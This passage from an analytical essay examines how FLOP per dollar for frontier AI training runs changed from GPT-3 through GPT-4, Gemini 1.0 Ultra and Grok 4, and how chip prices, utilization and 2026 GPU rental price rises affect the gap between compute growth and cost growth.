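There are good reasons to exclude these five models. The table lists the two AlphaGo systems at $500,000 and $600,000, which gives them 40 to 60 times fewer FLOP per dollar than JFT, a Google vision model from the same year. It also lists them with less compute than GNMT, a translation model from 2016, although Epoch AI elsewhere treats them as outliers with unusually high compute. Their costs probably include the simulated games that used most of their computation, while the compute figures don't.

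LUKE, ViT-G/14 and FLAN 137B have the opposite problem. Each has more than 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but an A100 running at peak speed would deliver only about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 70 cents an hour. FLAN 137B has the same $200,000 cost as LaMDA, another Google language model, but over five times the compute. The compute figures for these three models probably include an earlier training stage that the cost figures leave out.

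Without the five models, FLOP per dollar grew 1.5x a year, with a 90% interval of about 1.4x to 1.7x. That interval reflects only the scatter around the trend, not errors that affect many models in the same way. The rounding of costs in the table also affects it.

A gap of this size needs no large contribution from discounts or in-house chips. The 16-bit trend for Nvidia's data-center GPUs and the estimated growth in utilization are enough:

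1.41 × 1.10 = 1.55

Both numbers are uncertain, so the close match is partly luck. It still suggests that some of the leftover growth in the earlier calculations came from comparing different models, and that better hardware explains most of the gap.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 and GPT-4 show the factors at work in individual runs. Their compute and cost come from Epoch AI's table, and GPT-3's hardware details come from Patterson and colleagues. OpenAI has not published the equivalent details for GPT-4, and Patel and Wong (2023) say in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that the company keeps the model's architecture closed. The GPT-4 hardware details below therefore come from *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online post whose details are unconfirmed. The training time it gives matches the 90 to 100 days in Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more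 than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68x |
| Training cost | $2 million | $40 million | 20x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4x |
| Chips | 10,000 V100s | about 25,000 A100s | 2.5x |
| Training time | 14.8 days | 90 to 100 days | 6.4x |
| Chip-hours | 3.6 million | about 57 million | 16x |
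| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 2.5x |
| Utilization | 20% | 32% to 36% | 1.7x |
| Cost per chip-hour | $0.56 | $0.70 | 1.25x |

The models came out 2.8 years apart, so compute grew 4.5x a year, cost 2.9x and FLOP per dollar 1.55x. The last three rows account for the gain in FLOP per dollar:

2.5 × 1.7 ÷ 1.25 = 3.4

The A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100 and cost 1.25 times as much per hour, so performance per dollar doubled. That explains 57% of the gain, and higher utilization explains the other 43%. The number format contributed nothing directly, because the utilization figures for both runs are plausible only if they were calculated from peak 16-bit throughput.

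The hourly costs are consistent with the amortized method. Under its rules for purchase and training dates, both chips had been available for about 1.7 years when training began, so they had depreciated by the same proportion. At Cottier and colleagues' prices of $11,458 for a V100 and $15,000 for an A100, the method gives $0.50 and $0.64 per chip-hour before energy costs. The hourly cost therefore rose because the A100 had a higher price.

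The gain in FLOP per dollar is larger when measured from GPT-3, because GPT-3 had unusually low utilization. If GPT-3 had reached 30%, as DeepMind's Gopher did, FLOP per dollar would have risen only 2.3x by GPT-4, or 1.3x a year, and utilization would explain about 15% of the gain.

The 14.8-day figure for GPT-3's training time could also be too low. Patterson and colleagues list the chips' speed and the total compute among the values OpenAI measured, but not the training time, so they may have calculated the time from the other two. That calculation would leave out any time lost to breakdowns. The GPT-4 post attributes part of GPT-4's low utilization to failures that forced restarts. If GPT-3 also lost time to failures, its real FLOP per dollar was lower and the gain was larger than 3.4-fold.

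Rounding alone means that FLOP per dollar could have grown by anywhere from 1.3x to 1.8x a year. A cost listed as $2 million could be anything from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, and one listed as $40 million could be $35 million to $45 million. GPT-4's compute is not an independent check, since it is itself estimated from chip-hours.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the price of a TPU

Google DeepMind released Gemini 1.0 Ultra nine months after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's table, training the model took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $30 million. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 3.2 times the figure for GPT-4. FLOP per dollar grew 2.0x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini, compared with 1.55x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

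The difference comes mostly from the lower price of Google's chips, not their speed. Google trained Gemini on TPUs, and the TPU v4's peak performance is about 12% lower than the A100's. But Cottier and colleagues estimate that it cost Google $5,176, about a third of the A100's price, so it offered 2.6 times as much peak performance per dollar. The remaining factor of 1.2 could come from utilization, energy use or the age of the chips. Cottier and colleagues assume, for instance, that TPUs draw 43% of their rated power on average and GPUs 75%.

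PaLM 2, another Google model from 2023, has a similar 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The five models from other developers that year range from 0.4 to 1.0 × 10¹⁸.

Gemini's advantage therefore depends mostly on an estimated chip price. The table shows Gemini's cost recalculated with Epoch AI's newer estimate for the TPU v4 and with the price of an equivalent GPU. Both recalculations scale the whole cost with the chip price, which is slightly wrong because energy costs would stay the same.

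| Price of a TPU v4 | Cost of Gemini 1.0 Ultra | FLOP per dollar | Growth since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 (newer estimate) | $20 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2x a year |
| $5,176 (estimate used) | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0x a year |
| $12,119 (equivalent GPU) | $70 million | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5x a year |

If Gemini's TPUs are priced like equivalent GPUs, cost growth from GPT-3 to Gemini is almost the same as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In-house chips can therefore greatly affect one developer's costs even if they explain little of the trend across all frontier models, because Google was already using TPUs near the start of the period.

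## Whether the gap is narrowing

The gap between compute growth and cost growth appears smaller since 2020, at about 1.3x a year, but the evidence for a change is weak. The few cost estimates for models after 2023 don't show that it has narrowed further. Chip prices rose in 2026, which could narrow it, mainly for developers who rent chips.

### The case for narrowing

Part of the past growth in FLOP per dollar came from shorter number formats, which can't be shortened much further. In Pilz and colleagues' cluster data, shorter formats raised rated performance per dollar by about 1.11x a year. But the move to 4 bits has barely begun. The largest known FP4 training run was far smaller than Grok 4's, so the cost data don't yet reflect any savings from FP4. Those savings could help sustain the gap for a year or two.

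Utilization can't rise forever either. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 1.1x a year, so a gap of 1.55x would fall to 1.41x if utilization stopped rising. But that growth is uncertain, and if utilization wasn't contributing to the gap, the gap won't narrow when utilization levels off.

Even if both gains disappeared, buyers would still get about 1.4x more 16-bit performance per dollar each year, the long-run rate for Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The gap would close completely only if the price of a chip-hour rose as fast as chip speed.

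A chip shortage could narrow the gap by raising prices. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 5x for the training compute of frontier language models. Leading labs have outpaced the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once that share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so production would be hard to speed up, and labs would have to outbid each other for the available chips.

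Nvidia has already captured most of one generation's improvement, by charging about 2.5 times as much for the H100 as for the A100.

Nvidia would find it hard to repeat this every year. Its gross margin is 75%, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). If each year's chips did 1.4 times as much computation per dollar of production cost as the previous year's, Nvidia would have to raise its margin to 82% in the first year, 87% in the second and 91% in the third to keep the whole gain. It would then be charging 11 times its production cost instead of four times, and customers would have a strong reason to buy other chips.

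Suppliers further up the chain can also capture some of the gain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to memory. Some of that $20 billion went to more memory per chip rather than to higher prices. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

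In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so it is the latest model that can be added to the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that, as of July 2026, the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which is consistent with the Epoch AI costs below.

| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Change | Growth per year |
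|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | July 2025 | 2.3 years | |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24x | 3.9x |
| Training cost | $40 million | $500 million | 12.5x | 3.0x |
| FLOP per dollar | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9x | 1.3x |

FLOP per dollar grew 1.55x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so growth seems to have slowed. The chips and their prices show where:

| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Change |
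|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A100 | H100 | |
| Chip-hours | about 57 million | 246 million | 4.3x |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 990 | 3.2x |
| Share of 16-bit peak achieved | 33% | 57% | 1.7x |
| Cost per chip-hour | $0.70 | $2.00 | 2.8x |

The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but cost 2.8 times as much per hour, so its peak performance per dollar was only about 1.1 times as high. The A100 had doubled the V100's performance per dollar. If the H100 had doubled it again, FLOP per dollar would have grown 1.7x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The small gain from the A100 to the H100 is therefore enough to explain the whole slowdown.

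Chip prices suggest a somewhat larger gain from moving from A100s to H100s. On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, an A100 scored 0.63 in early 2023. The H100 scored 0.80 then and 0.90 in late 2024, after its price fell. A developer who switched in late 2024 therefore gained a factor of about 1.4. With a gain of 1.4 instead of 1.1, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would have been about 1.5x a year, close to the earlier rate.

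The estimates for Grok 4 have two other problems, which push in opposite directions. Its compute looks too high for its chip-hours:

5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ (246 million × 3,600) = 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip

Epoch AI's estimates of compute and chip-hours imply that xAI's training run reached 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, more than Nvidia's own engineers reached in short benchmarks. xAI may have used FP8, in which case the run reached a more ordinary 29% of the chip's higher FP8 peak, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI based both on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would have produced only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

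The cost, on the other hand, may be too high to compare with GPT-4's. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways and got $490 million both times. One used rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The other spread the purchase price of the chips over an estimated useful life and added electricity. Cottier and colleagues' formula, which produced the GPT-4 figure, first reduces the value of the chips for their age. Suppose an H100 cost $30,000 and training began two years after the chip reached buyers, when the formula leaves 52% of its value:

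$30,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.52 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 = $1.16 per chip-hour

Electricity adds about 16 cents at the middle of Epoch AI's price range, which brings the run to about $325 million.

| Assumptions for Grok 4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Growth in FLOP per dollar since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | 1.3x a year |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | 1.1x a year |
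| Same cost formula as GPT-4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $325 million | 1.6x a year |
| Both changes | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | $325 million | 1.4x a year |

The 1.55x growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is within the range of 1.1x to 1.6x, so these two models alone can't show that the gap has narrowed.

### Two rates of cost growth

Epoch AI publishes two figures for the growth of training cost. Its November 2026 dashboard lists 3.5x a year, alongside 5x for compute, which implies a gap of 1.4x. Its page on training costs still lists 2.4x. If the newer figure measured recent growth and the older one earlier growth, the gap would have narrowed considerably.

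The dashboard dates the compute trend from 2020 but doesn't list the models or years used to calculate the 3.5x. The table on the cost page can be used to test how the starting year affects the trend. A trend fitted to the table's 51 models released by the end of 2023 reproduces the 2.4x. The fits below leave out the five models whose compute and cost don't seem to match, such as AlphaGo Zero.

| Models released | Number | Compute growth | Cost growth | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
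|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2023 | 46 | 4.3x | 2.8x | 1.5x |
| 2016 to July 2025 | 54 | 4.5x | 3.0x | 1.5x |
| 2020 to 2023 | 27 | 4.9x | 3.9x | 1.3x |
| 2020 to July 2025 | 35 | 5.0x | 4.0x | 1.3x |

Estimated cost growth rises from about 3x to about 4x a year when the data start in 2020 instead of 2016, whichever end date is used. Adding models from 2024 and 2025 changes the estimate very little. So the 3.5x figure most likely reflects a later starting year, and costs were already growing that fast before GPT-4 came out. They have risen more slowly since then. If costs had grown 3.5x a year from GPT-4 onward, a model released at the same time as Grok 4 would have cost about $730 million.

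The gap may well have narrowed around 2020. FLOP per dollar grew 1.7x a year before 2020 and 1.3x a year from 2020 on, and the earlier years include the first matrix-multiplication units and much of the switch to 16-bit training. But the gap could also have stayed the same, because the 90% intervals overlap. The later interval is 1.1x to 1.4x, while the earlier one runs from about 1.2x to 2.4x because the 19 models from before 2020 are so scattered.

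Only eight models in the table came out after 2023, and they suggest a one-time increase rather than a steady one. Among developers other than Google, the median rose from about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023 to 1.0 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 and 2025. But the figure was 1.0 × 10¹⁸ for both xAI's Grok-2, released in August 2024, and Grok 4, released 11 months later.

### Price rises from 2025 to 2027

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, after H100 rents had fallen for more than two years. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. The contract prices below are midpoints of the ranges published in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

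| Date | One-year H100 contract, per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 |

The rise undid about a year and a half of falling prices but left rental prices below their 2023 level. SemiAnalysis attributes it to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation, while expensive memory was limiting new supply. By March 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

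Later prices are for other kinds of rental, so they don't extend the series. An index of completed H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026, up 4.6% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite of posted and contract prices, which went from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026 while one-year contract prices jumped. Providers often leave posted prices unchanged for months, even when they have nothing left to rent.

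The market for B200s appears even tighter. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spare B200 capacity at Amazon. By November, SemiAnalysis' composite price for the B200 was $3.68 an hour. These prices are for very different kinds of rental, so they don't show how much the price rose or fell over the year.

Server prices are rising as well. On August 22, 2026, Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15% more in many cases for servers shipping in early 2027. The increases cover Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems and depend on how much memory each system has. Fortune, which carried the story, says the server makers passed on the news. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, an article for the GPU rental company Akash, cites a similar figure, 17%, from The Information. That increase adds at least $5 billion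 to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

Expensive memory is the reported cause. Narahari cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for a GB300 rack. Memory accounts for $1.6 million of the difference. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising through 2027 at a slowing pace.

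Earlier in 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis. Some buyers then delayed or dropped their projects, which made rental capacity even scarcer.

A 15% increase in server prices would slow the growth of FLOP per dollar but not stop it. Hardware makes up about 91% of amortized cost, so the cost of a run would rise by about 14% if networking prices rose by the same percentage. In a year when FLOP per dollar would otherwise have grown 1.4x, it would grow about 1.2x. After that, growth would return to its previous rate unless prices rose again.

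The increase also makes Vera Rubin harder to justify for training. SemiAnalysis had put its ownership cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, 1.94 times that of a GB200. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A 15% rise in server prices would therefore raise the hourly cost to about $3.89. A training run would then have to go 2.1 times as fast on Vera Rubin to cost the same as on a GB200 bought at the old price.

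### Why owners and renters see different gaps

When H100 rents rose in 2026, a developer that had bought its H100s in 2024 paid no more for them, and one with a one-year rental contract wasn't affected until the contract ended. The table compares how the cost of an identical H100 run changed between October 2025 and March 2026, excluding energy.

| Developer | Change in hourly cost | Change in FLOP per dollar |
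|---|---|---|
| Owner, by the amortized formula | −13% | +14% |
| Renter with a contract from October | None | None |
| Renter signing a new contract | +38% | −28% |

The owner's cost falls because the formula depreciates the chips at the same rate every year, regardless of the market. At one-year contract prices, a run as large as Grok 4, with 246 million H100-hours, would have cost $418 million in October and $578 million in March.

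Developers that need capacity quickly can pay more for it, as Anthropic did in 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, up from $5.6 billion on compute in the second. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts in its November 2026 securities filing. Anthropic also has long-term agreements with several suppliers, so its average cost rose less than the price of the extra capacity. The filing covers all of its computing and doesn't show how much the short-term contracts added to the cost of any training run.

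Rising rents also undermine the amortized method. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, an H100 retains 38% of its original price after three years. If a three-year-old H100 still rents for as much as it did when new, it has probably lost much less than 62% of its value. It must have lost some, because it has fewer years of use left, but rents don't show how much. Resale prices would, but EconoTimes notes that neither of its October figures covers secondhand chips.

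The hourly cost depends heavily on the assumed rate. These figures exclude energy and are for an H100 with a total hardware cost of $31,250, Patel and Nishball's August 2025 estimate.

| Value lost in a year | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 32% of the purchase price, the formula's starting rate | $1.15 |
| 17%, from spreading the price over six years | $0.59 |
| 10% | $0.36 |
| None | $0 |

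Many cloud companies spread the price of their chips over six years, which financial analysts used to criticize. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents support longer lifetimes, because old chips keep earning money. If a researcher switched from the formula's rate to six years for recent models only, those models' estimated hardware cost would fall by half, and the gap would appear to widen even though training hadn't become cheaper.

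The last row understates the cost of training on a chip that holds its value. It counts only energy, but an owner that trains its own model also gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. In March 2026, that rent was $2.35 an hour, minus the expense of serving a customer. During a shortage, an amortized estimate based on actual resale values would make training look cheaper just as computing power became more valuable. Rental cost avoids this problem, but it overstates what an owner pays.

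### What could widen the gap

The cost data don't yet include a frontier model trained on Blackwell. Owners get about 1.6 times as much 16-bit performance per dollar from the GB200 as from the H100. Renters may get more or less, depending on the kind of price they pay. The advertised prices below are Narahari's medians from an index of 69 providers.

| Type of price | H100 | Newer chip | Price ratio | Gain in 16-bit peak per dollar |
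|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, July 2026 | $1.17 | $1.86 (GB200) | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Composite rent, November 2026 | $2.82 | $3.68 (B200) | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Advertised rent, August 2026 | $3.38 | $6.22 (B200) | 1.8x | 1.2x |
| Advertised rent, August 2026 | $3.38 | $7.98 (B300) | 2.4x | 1.0x |

At advertised prices, a developer training in 16 bits would gain nothing by moving from H100s to B300s. This fits SemiAnalysis's observation that H100s can still be the best value for some training work. Large developers rarely pay advertised prices, so the ownership figures are probably closer to what a frontier run costs.

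At 1.4x a year, FLOP per dollar takes about 17 months to grow by a factor of 1.6. To keep up that pace, a model with 1.6 times Grok 4's FLOP per dollar would have to come out within 17 months of Grok 4, by about December 2026. If it came out a year later, growth would average only about 1.2x a year, unless utilization or precision also improved.

FP4 could provide some of that improvement without raising the hourly price. Thinking Machines Lab reported an 8% speedup for pre-training, which suggests that developers will benefit from FP4's higher peak speed gradually, as they move more of the work to FP4 and remove other bottlenecks.

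TPUs could put pressure on Nvidia's prices, because a developer that can buy them has a better chance of negotiating a discount even if it stays with Nvidia. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects TPU sales to outside customers to reach $75 billion in 2027, EconoTimes reports.

However, Google and Nvidia need memory from the same three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. More TPUs would weaken Nvidia's hold on the market but increase demand for memory. They would make training much cheaper only if memory makers could expand production fast enough to supply both Google and Nvidia.
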